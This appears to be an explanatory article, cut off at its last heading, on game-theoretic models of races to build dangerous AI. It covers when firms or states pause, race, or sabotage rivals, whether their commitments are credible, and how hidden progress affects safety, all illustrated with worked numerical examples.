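# Slowing down or sabotaging rivals out of fear: incentives, credibility and effects on safety

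## A development race with a shared danger

In a development race with a shared danger, firms, states or laboratories compete to be first to build a technology that could cause a shared disaster, one that harms every competitor no matter who causes it. The prize is what the winner gains over the loser, such as a market, a military lead or control over how others use the invention. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, names autonomous weapons, weapons in space and synthetic biology with pandemic potential as plausible cases. Most recent writing is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the whole range of human cognitive work.

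Competitors in such a race trade speed against safety. Testing a system, finding its faults and releasing it in stages all take time, and a rival can use that time to catch up or pull ahead. An actor that skips these precautions finishes sooner but increases the risk to itself and to its rivals, however careful those rivals are with their own work.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Other heads of American AI firms voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh write that one obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead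 if it slows down. They contrast this with the economist Thomas Schelling's earlier observation that rivals with a common interest in avoiding a bad outcome can also hold each other back.

### Two fears

A fearful competitor may fear the disaster, a rival's victory, or both, and its behaviour depends heavily on which. Fear of the disaster is a reason to go slowly, but fear of a rival's victory is a reason to hurry, so a competitor with both fears has conflicting incentives.

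In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe why advocates of racing fear a rival's victory. These advocates believe that whoever controls AGI first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and that an authoritarian state with such a lead could make its rule permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the lead would be so large, since a competitor slightly behind might steal the leading system or soon match it. A smaller lead would give competitors less reason to fear coming second.

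Fear of disaster alone does not determine what to do. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes two responses to the prospect that someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world and destroys humanity. One is to try to build an equally powerful but harmless machine first, and the other is to try to stop anyone from building such machines. An essay in Time describes the worry behind trying to build first, which is that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may decide everyone's future.

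### Slowing down, obstructing, and what to ask of each

A competitor can change its own speed or its rival's. It slows down unilaterally when it cuts its own speed without a binding promise from the others to do the same. The slowdown is conditional if the competitor says it will speed up again if rivals don't follow. Obstruction is any act meant to slow a rival, including covert sabotage, a cyberattack, an armed attack, or denial of supplies such as advanced chips. An armed attack is preemptive when the attacker strikes because the other side seems about to strike, and preventive when it strikes now because the other side will be stronger later. Obstruction is not limited to cautious actors. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a state bent on winning has reason both to avoid slowing itself and to slow its competitors.

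When an actor slows down or obstructs a rival, we can ask whether the move benefits that actor, whether others find it credible, and whether it lowers the total danger.

An actor's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the others do. When every actor is playing a best response, none can gain by changing only its own choice. This is called an equilibrium, and it can be bad for all of them.

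Much of the value of a pause or a threat depends on how the rival responds, so it matters whether the rival believes it. A promise or threat is credible if the actor would have reason to carry it out when the time came, and many useful promises are not credible. Suppose the leader in a race offers to share its gains if the laggard stands down. Once the leader has won, nothing compels it to share, so the laggard may refuse a bargain that would have left both better off. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI for domination. Secrecy makes promises even harder to rely on. The longer the detection lag (the time between a rival's secret advance and its discovery), the more the rival can gain by cheating before anyone responds.

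An actor can also benefit from a move that does not reduce the total danger. Economists call actors' choices strategic complements if one actor's caution makes its rivals more cautious, and strategic substitutes if it makes them less cautious. A careful actor may achieve very little if its rivals speed up in response. The total danger also depends on the hazard, which is the rate per unit of time at which the disaster strikes given that it has not struck yet, and on how long that hazard lasts. A year at a low hazard can therefore be safer than a month at a high one.

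### An invented example: pause or race

This example and its numbers are invented. Two competitors each choose once whether to pause or race, without seeing the other's choice. If there is no disaster, a sole winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets 0. If there is a disaster, neither side gets the prize and each loses C, measured in units of the prize. If both pause, there is no disaster and each gets 0.5. If only one races, the risk of disaster is 20%, and the racer wins if no disaster happens. If both race, the risk is 30% and each side is equally likely to win.

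An actor that races alone therefore has an 80% chance of gaining 1 and a 20% chance of losing C, for an average of 0.8 − 0.2C. If both race, there is a 70% chance of a prize, of which each can expect half, and a 30% chance that each loses C, for an average of 0.35 − 0.3C.

| What the two sides do | Risk of disaster | Actor's expected payoff | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
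| Actor races, rival pauses | 20% | 0.8 − 0.2C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Actor pauses, rival races | 20% | −0.2C | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Both race | 30% | 0.35 − 0.3C | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.85 |

If the rival pauses, racing beats pausing when 0.8 − 0.2C is more than 0.5, which is true when C is below 1.5. If the rival races, racing beats pausing when 0.35 − 0.3C is more than −0.2C, which is true when C is below 3.5. These two thresholds divide the possible values of C into three ranges.

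**When C is below 1.5**, racing is best whatever the rival does, so both race, although both would do better if both paused. At C = 1, each gets 0.05 instead of 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND research institute who devised it in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent.

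When **C is between 1.5 and 3.5**, each side's best response is to copy its rival. There are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, and each side prefers the one where both pause. Game theorists call this a trust game or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so each will hunt it only if confident enough that the other will too.

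**C above 3.5.** Pausing is best whatever the rival does. An actor in this range stops even while the other side races on.

When C = 2, an actor should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to pause. If the rival pauses, the actor gains 0.1 by pausing too (0.5 against 0.4). If the rival races, the actor loses 0.15 by pausing (−0.4 against −0.25). If q is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is therefore the better bet when 0.1q is greater than 0.15(1 − q). An actor that thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race should race, even though it would prefer to pause if it were sure the rival would too. The confidence required falls as the disaster gets worse, from certainty at C = 1.5 to about 14% at C = 3 and zero at C = 3.5.

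The thresholds depend as much on how likely a disaster is as on how bad it would be. A threshold of 3.5 may seem absurdly low if "disaster" means human extinction, but it assumes a risk of 20% with one racer and 30% with two. If those risks shrink tenfold, to 2% and 3%, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does until C reaches 24, and pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does only above 48.5. Two governments that agree on how bad a disaster would be can therefore still fall in different ranges because they disagree about how likely it is.

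Much of the disagreement over whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma is about whether the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared cost. Abraham and colleagues leave this open. In their account, developers face a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and otherwise a game in which mutual restraint is also stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is the second kind of game, a trust dilemma. If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, then a race to build it also raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. The assumption that makes the prize look large therefore also makes the race look worse. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects to the phrase "arms race" on related grounds, since developers are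 plainly going fast but this doesn't prove that going fast is in their interest.

Actors may also differ in their estimates of C. If one side puts C at 4 and the other at 1, the more fearful side pauses, the other races, and a 20% risk remains. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar split, which they call "subversion", when a front-runner is secure enough to pause and a laggard sees an opportunity to race.

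### Only the danger removed counts

Each threshold is the expected prize that an actor gives up by pausing, divided by the danger that its pause removes. Against a rival that pauses, the actor gives up 0.3 (the difference between 0.8 and 0.5) and removes 20 percentage points of risk, so the threshold is 0.3 divided by 0.2, or 1.5. Against a rival that races, it gives up 0.35 and removes only 10 points, because the rival's own 20% remains, so the threshold rises to 3.5. Fear of the disaster restrains an actor only in proportion to the danger that its own pause removes, because the danger the rival would create anyway is the same whether the actor pauses or races.

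In the extreme case, the risk is the same, say 20%, whether one side races or both do. Pausing while a rival races then removes no danger, and no value of C, however large, makes it worthwhile. Abraham and colleagues assume this case, since in their account the shared cost falls on both countries as soon as either accelerates. Tan reaches the same result by comparing the payoffs of the first and second actors to deploy AGI. Both carry the same expected loss from a disaster, so the loss cancels, and Tan concludes that a worse disaster does nothing to deter deployment. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait.

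The size of the disaster cancels out of Tan's comparison only because the comparison assumes that somebody will deploy regardless of what the actor does. If there is a fair chance that the rival will hold back too, a pause can prevent the disaster altogether, and its size matters again. This is why Abraham and colleagues, who also give a lone pause no effect on the danger, still find mutual restraint stable when the shared harm is great enough.

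Restraint can even add danger if it lets a more careless rival finish first. An actor that thinks its rival is more careless therefore has an extra incentive to hurry, which Tan calls a "saviour premium" and sets equal to the harm from the disaster times the difference between the two sides' chances of a safe outcome. If an actor rates its own chance at 90% and its rival's at 70%, and the disaster is twice as bad as the prize is good, the premium is worth 0.4 times the prize. The premium grows with the fear of disaster, so the most worried competitor may have the most reason to race. It also depends on self-assessment, and when two laboratories each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

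Advocates of racing argue that if the other side is racing, most of the risk already exists and joining in adds little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what an actor should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They reply that no rival is that certain to race, and that an actor who races makes its rival more likely to race by convincing it that it must. If so, pausing also prevents any danger the rival would have created in response. The example cannot show how large this indirect effect is, because it holds the rival's choice fixed.

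The risks assumed in the example also make the two sides' pauses complements. One racer creates 20 points of danger and a second adds only 10, so a rival's pause always makes pausing more attractive. Suppose instead that one racer creates a 5% risk and two create a 30% risk, perhaps because haste on both sides leads to carelessness. At C = 4, pauses are then substitutes, and the best response is to race if the rival pauses and pause if the rival races. Each side would prefer the other to be the careful one. In this game, known as chicken, one actor's visible caution encourages the other to race.

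### Why a lone pause tempts an actor to obstruct

Under the original risks, an actor that fears the disaster greatly, with C = 10, pauses whatever the rival does. If the rival races, pausing raises the actor's expected payoff from −2.65 to −2, but the actor still bears the rival's 20% risk, which it cannot reduce by restraining itself further. Stopping the rival as well would raise its payoff to 0.5. Removing the danger accounts for 2 of that further gain of 2.5, and recovering a half-share of the prize accounts for the rest. The more the actor fears the disaster, the more it gains from obstruction. These figures leave out all the drawbacks of obstruction, including the chance that it fails and the chance that the victim retaliates.

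An actor that fears disaster only because it would lose the prize also has a motive for sabotage. When C = 0, each side can expect 0.35 if both race, but a side that disables its rival and races on alone can expect 0.8. Sabotage cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to zero if the saboteur has itself paused, but only from 30% to 20% if it keeps racing, in which case the loser also has a grievance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states that face being left behind to consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centres, and the incentive is strongest when the rival's victory seems close.

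## Models of a single choice: does one actor's caution slow its rivals?

In the simplest formal models of a race, each actor chooses its speed or its level of safety once, with its rivals in mind. We can therefore use these models to work out how a rival would respond to one actor's caution. The answers differ, and much depends on whether the cautious actor is ahead or behind.

### Safety depends on the size of the lead

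Later writers treat *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, as the foundation for models of this kind. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack restate its model and use it to study profit-sharing agreements.

Each team has a capability, a number that reflects its talent and money, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that no disaster happens equals the winner's safety, whatever the losers chose, so a winner with a safety of 0.4 exposes everyone to a 60% chance of disaster.

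A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it fears a rival's victory relative to disaster. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader chooses the highest safety that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader sets its safety at s, the runner-up can overtake by setting its own just below s − 0.2. Winning this way is worth about s − 0.2 to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5s. These are equal when s is 0.4. The leader stops there because the runner-up would overtake if it were any safer, and being less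 safe would add risk without helping it win.

The result is a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe and still win.

Adding teams increases the risk because it shrinks the average lead. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with two teams, 85% with three and 90% with five.

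Better information can increase the risk too. In the two-team case, with the same payoffs, the risk is 80% if both teams know both capabilities but 70% if neither team knows any capability, even its own. A team that can see a small gap knows exactly how much safety to give up to overtake its rival, whereas without that information each cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning.

The risks are so high partly because the model trades safety against capability one for one and treats zero safety as certain disaster. The direction of each effect is more informative than its size.

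### A runner-up's promise and a leader's promise

In the 2016 model, no team can commit to a safety level in advance, but the payoffs show what would happen if one could. If the runner-up commits to full safety, with the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can also choose full safety and still win, because it keeps its 0.2 advantage in score. The risk of disaster then falls from 60% to zero, and the runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

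The difficulty is credibility, because once the leader has chosen full safety, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, which raises the runner-up's payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. A leader that expects this will not choose full safety.

In this model, a promise by the leader works differently, because the runner-up responds by overtaking. If the leader raises its safety only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.5, and sticks to it, the runner-up wins with a safety of just under 0.3, and the risk rises from 60% to 70%. If the leader binds itself to full safety, the runner-up wins with just under 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. That helps everyone except the leader, which gives up the win and has an expected payoff of about 0.4 with or without the promise.

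### Two states, with and without a leader

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two equal countries each choose between baseline and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Both lose c if either accelerates.

Accelerating alone therefore improves a country's chance of finishing first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and one country's caution has no effect on the other. If it is less than c, each country does best by copying the other, as in the middle range of the earlier pause-or-race example. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

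Roussel and colleagues add a frontrunner and a laggard. In their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, each state either races or pauses. Pausing means slower but completely safe development, so a state that pauses can still win. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and every state loses C in a catastrophe.

They describe four "worlds" that differ in which outcomes are stable. The table gives the values of C that produce each world, calculated from their formulas for a winner-takes-all race in which speed counts heavily. In the last column, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

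| World | What the two states do | Equal states | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not arise |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not arise | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

In the Subversion case, a fearful frontrunner pauses, but this does not slow the laggard. At C = 2, the frontrunner expects a payoff of 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races alongside the laggard, so it pauses. If the laggard paused too, it would have only a 12% chance of winning. Racing raises that chance to 38% and, despite the added danger, raises the laggard's expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21.

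The frontrunner's pause still reduces the probability of a catastrophe, from 15% if both raced to about 6%, because a catastrophe now requires the laggard both to win and to fail. This depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own system, in which case the laggard's haste would be dangerous even when the frontrunner won.

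The laggard has more influence over the frontrunner than the frontrunner has over the laggard. With the gap used in the table, if the frontrunner knows the laggard will pause, its best choice is to pause too, however small C is. The laggard follows a frontrunner's pause only if C is above 3.6.

The assumed risk of 15% is a rough choice. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction is often about 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of a comparably bad outcome. Respondents estimated how AI might turn out, whereas the model requires an estimate of how much danger racing adds compared with pausing.

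Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about the technology makes a pause more attractive. Doubling their measure of uncertainty lowers the value of C above which equal states both pause from 8.9 to about 2.2. They interpret the measure as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations somebody always wins. The measure actually changes how much a burst of speed improves a state's odds of winning. When it is higher, speed improves those odds less, so a state has less to gain from racing.

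### Racing for something with a negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives goes up.

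Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first, yet all the firms keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. As an example with invented numbers, say the prize is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −10, and the chance of a catastrophe is 12% whoever builds AGI. Building it first is then worth 0.88 − 1.2, or −0.32, to a firm, while a rival building it first is worth −1.2. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it is better off by 0.88 if it gets there first.

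Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm in this position credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A firm gives up safety for speed in order to win races that a rival would otherwise have won. If the rival slows down, there are fewer such races to take from it, so the same sacrifice of safety gains less. Caution is therefore a strategic complement. The commitment has to be credible because the cautious firm would still do better by going somewhat faster than it promised. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may also call for industry-wide rules because common limits would reduce the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety.

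If firms have more resources to spend, AGI always arrives sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. Cutting off computing power in such a market could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between one laboratory's restraint and a rule that binds them all. In the model, three equal laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

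More capable models are more dangerous, both while they are in use and while a laboratory is training their successors. But safety knowledge accumulates over time and makes every later model less dangerous than it would otherwise be. Slower development therefore means more months of exposure to danger, but also more safety knowledge by the time the most dangerous models arrive. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

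When the three laboratories race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule made all three spend the same share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, that share would be 0.06%, the takeoff period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%. Capability would still advance because total computing power doubles every six months.

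Gan attributes the difference to the hazard externality and the contest for commercial leadership. Each laboratory adds to a danger that threatens all three but counts only its own share. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals also has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third when all three are level.

To compare these forces, Gan calculates how much danger, measured as hazard added up over the whole period, an extra month of delay must remove before a laboratory accepts it. For racing laboratories, this threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Laboratories acting together would accept a month's delay that removed 0.0025, which just covers the discounting. A racing laboratory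 requires about 0.083, made up of 0.0025 for discounting, 0.005 for the hazard externality and 0.075 for the contest.

The contest looks less dominant when Gan removes each force separately. Removing only the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, while removing only the hazard externality lowers it to 33%. The forces reinforce each other, because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take more risks for the same improvement in its odds of winning.

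Gan then holds one laboratory at a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk, one restrained | Catastrophe risk, same rule for all | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even when one laboratory almost stops, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. Most of the reduction in risk comes from that laboratory's own restraint. Gan's figures imply that if its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%. The rivals' slowing lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

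The model's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. Gan therefore assumes the speed of the race and derives the 69 months and the rivals' responses from the model.

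If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but removing the contest closes 69% of the gap instead of 91%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed racing speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimates are between 5% and 10%, but these are general forecasts, and a forecast for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

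In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, they all slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without that rule. No laboratory can get ahead, so there is no contest. Each laboratory's research also moves all of them forward together, so each takes into account all the danger it adds. In practice, laboratories release findings after a delay and keep some research private, which restores part of the incentive to race.

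### What makes rivals slow down or speed up

One actor's caution can change a rival's incentives by changing the danger or the odds of winning. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, it changes the danger. The shared harm disappears only if both countries hold back, so when one does, the other can remove the harm by holding back too. If the harm is large enough, one country's caution encourages the other's.

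In Gan's model, each laboratory adds its own hazard to the total. When one laboratory shows restraint, the others' chance of survival rises by the same proportion whatever they do, so the added safety gives them no reason to change speed. They respond only because their odds of winning the prize also improve.

Better odds of winning give a laboratory more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if its odds were poor, they are now closer to even, where a head start makes the most difference, and that is a reason to speed up. Gan shows that when one of N equal laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. This is always true with two laboratories, but with three the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and with five more than 15 times. If the prize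 is smaller than the threshold, the rivals speed up. In Gan's main case the prize is exactly at the threshold, so a very small slowdown has no effect on the others, and only a larger one slows them.

Gan's laboratories start level, but the same formula implies that a leader and a laggard respond differently to a rival's caution. With the prize in Gan's main case, a laboratory with less than a one-third chance of winning speeds up when a rival slows slightly, while one with a better chance slows down too. A leader therefore slows down in response to a laggard's caution, but its own caution encourages the laggard to speed up. The 2016 model and the one by Roussel and colleagues show the same difference, although in those models only the winner's work is dangerous.

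This is discouraging for a fearful leader, because rivals are less likely to copy a leader's caution than anyone else's, and it gives a fearful laggard more influence than its position suggests. However, each choice in these models is final, so a leader that pauses cannot start again when a laggard draws level. It could do so in the model by Fudenberg and Koh, where firms adjust their speed at every date.

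## Models of a race over time: pausing, catching up and hidden progress

In the September 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, each of two firms immediately sees what the other does. A leader that slows down can therefore speed up again as soon as its rival fails to reciprocate, which limits what it loses by slowing down.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety also advances as research and institutions improve, which the model represents as a threshold that rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a risk of disaster that never falls, and usually rises, as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms'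 profits.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing in itself, so a firm would slow down only because of the danger or to influence its rival.

A firm "paces" when it develops at speed g, exactly as fast as safety improves. Two firms that pace along the threshold can continue forever without risk. If they race instead, they move away from the threshold at speed 1 − g, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually because the hazard never ends.

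The outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing forever worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), the net effect of its own extra progress, which raises its profits, and its rival's, which lowers them. When the effective hazard is below this amount, the extra growth is worth the danger. No promise to pace will then last, because either firm can start racing and do at least as well as if both had raced, whatever the other does.

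The higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies when the rival will race regardless. The rival's progress then harms the firm equally whether or not the firm slows down, so the firm weighs the danger only against the gain from its own extra speed. Because the hazard depends on whichever firm is in front, a firm with a lead can avoid the danger for a while by slowing to speed g. Above this cutoff, slowing is worth the lost growth even if the rival never slows down.

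| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Which strategies are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | From 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

### Letting a rival catch up

In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader chooses when to wait for it, and both firms pace once they are level at the threshold.

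Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Pacing forever from a tie at the threshold is worth 0.4 times a firm's current rate of profit, and racing forever is worth 0.3448 times that rate.

The leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival has 0.10. If the leader slows to speed 0.5 while the rival races at speed 1, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Nobody is in danger during this period. The leader's profits stay flat because its own progress raises them exactly as much as the rival's progress lowers them.

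If the rival then keeps racing, the leader's best response is to race too. In that case, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 in total, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. It has given up its lead and only postponed the danger. But if the rival follows the pacing strategy, both firms pace from then on, the danger never returns, and by the same calculation slowing down earns the leader 0.3699.

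An unreciprocated slowdown therefore lowers the leader's expected payoff by about 1.5%, while a reciprocated one raises it by about 7%. On these figures, the leader should try slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to pace once they are level. This threshold is low, but it assumes the leader can see immediately that its rival is still racing.

Both kinds of rival race while they are behind, so the leader cannot tell which kind it faces until its lead has gone. A laggard that speeds up during the leader's pause may therefore still be willing to cooperate. If it slowed down too, it would take longer to catch up, and the leader would have less reason to wait.

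In the middle range, a conditional slowdown is credible. A firm can announce that it will pace for as long as its rival does and race forever after any breach. It would have reason to carry out this threat because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat can sustain permanent pacing only if each firm prefers pacing together to racing together, so one firm's fear, however great, is not enough if its rival would rather race. The firms in their model care only about lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

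### Faster safety work and late pauses

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety favours pacing. It makes racing less dangerous, but it also lets firms develop faster while pacing, so they gain less by racing, and this second effect is larger. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer stable. Greater patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst danger comes late in a race.

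Pausing is less attractive once capability is far above the threshold. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so firms must survive the wait while safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms do better by pausing only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time. If the wait is longer, each firm would rather race, even though it knows how the race will end. A leader slightly above the threshold may also race a little longer before waiting for its rival.

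### How long can progress stay hidden?

These results assume that firms see each other's capabilities immediately. AI companies often use their newest models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it. Until the firm deploys a new system, it doesn't affect profits or risk, and the rival can't see it.

A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but by then the firm that cheated has a lasting lead of (1 − g) times the lag.

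Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the higher one. Between the cutoffs there is a longest tolerable lag, at which cheating is worth as much as pacing. The table applies the formula to the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last | Lead gained by cheating at that lag |
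|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 or more | Any | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a firm that cheated could build a lead that raised its profits by about 36% compared with a race between equals, which is not quite enough to make up for the danger. At a hazard of 0.6, the danger deters cheating so little that even a short lag undermines pacing. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when firms think the technology is only moderately dangerous.

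The lags cannot be converted into months, because Fudenberg and Koh chose their values for illustration. Their discount rate of 3 means that a profit one unit of time away is worth 5% of the same profit today. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator.

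### If stopping is final

A firm that dismantles its programme cannot easily resume. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that race at full speed until they stop for good. In the model, the danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. After stopping, each firm keeps earning profits from what it has already built.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither develops its technology beyond the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Competition can still carry the technology further than a monopolist would take it, but not past that point.

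Suppose instead that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. If we treat a unit of time in Fudenberg and Koh's example as a year, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 times, and stopping alone, with no response from the rival, is worth 0.74 times. If the average delay is longer than 15 years, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. If it is shorter, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, unless disaster strikes first.

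That limit seems very generous, since disaster arrives after an average of only one year of racing. With an average delay of 15 years, news of the stop has only about a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping first is still worth the gamble because survival is worth so much more than the profits from continuing.

The firms in this example know that their rival is rational. If instead each fears that the other will never stop, faster detection can make them less likely to stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection takes three years on average, both can agree to stop immediately, though racing forever is also an equilibrium. If it takes one year, racing is the only equilibrium. Because proof that the other had stopped would come quickly, each firm prefers to wait for it before stopping, so neither stops. If detection takes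 less than about seven months, a firm gains by stopping first because a willing rival will respond in time.

Even with immediate detection, a firm in this example gains by stopping first only if it thinks there is at least about a 5% chance that its rival is willing to stop too, so better monitoring cannot entirely replace trust.

### The "suicide region"

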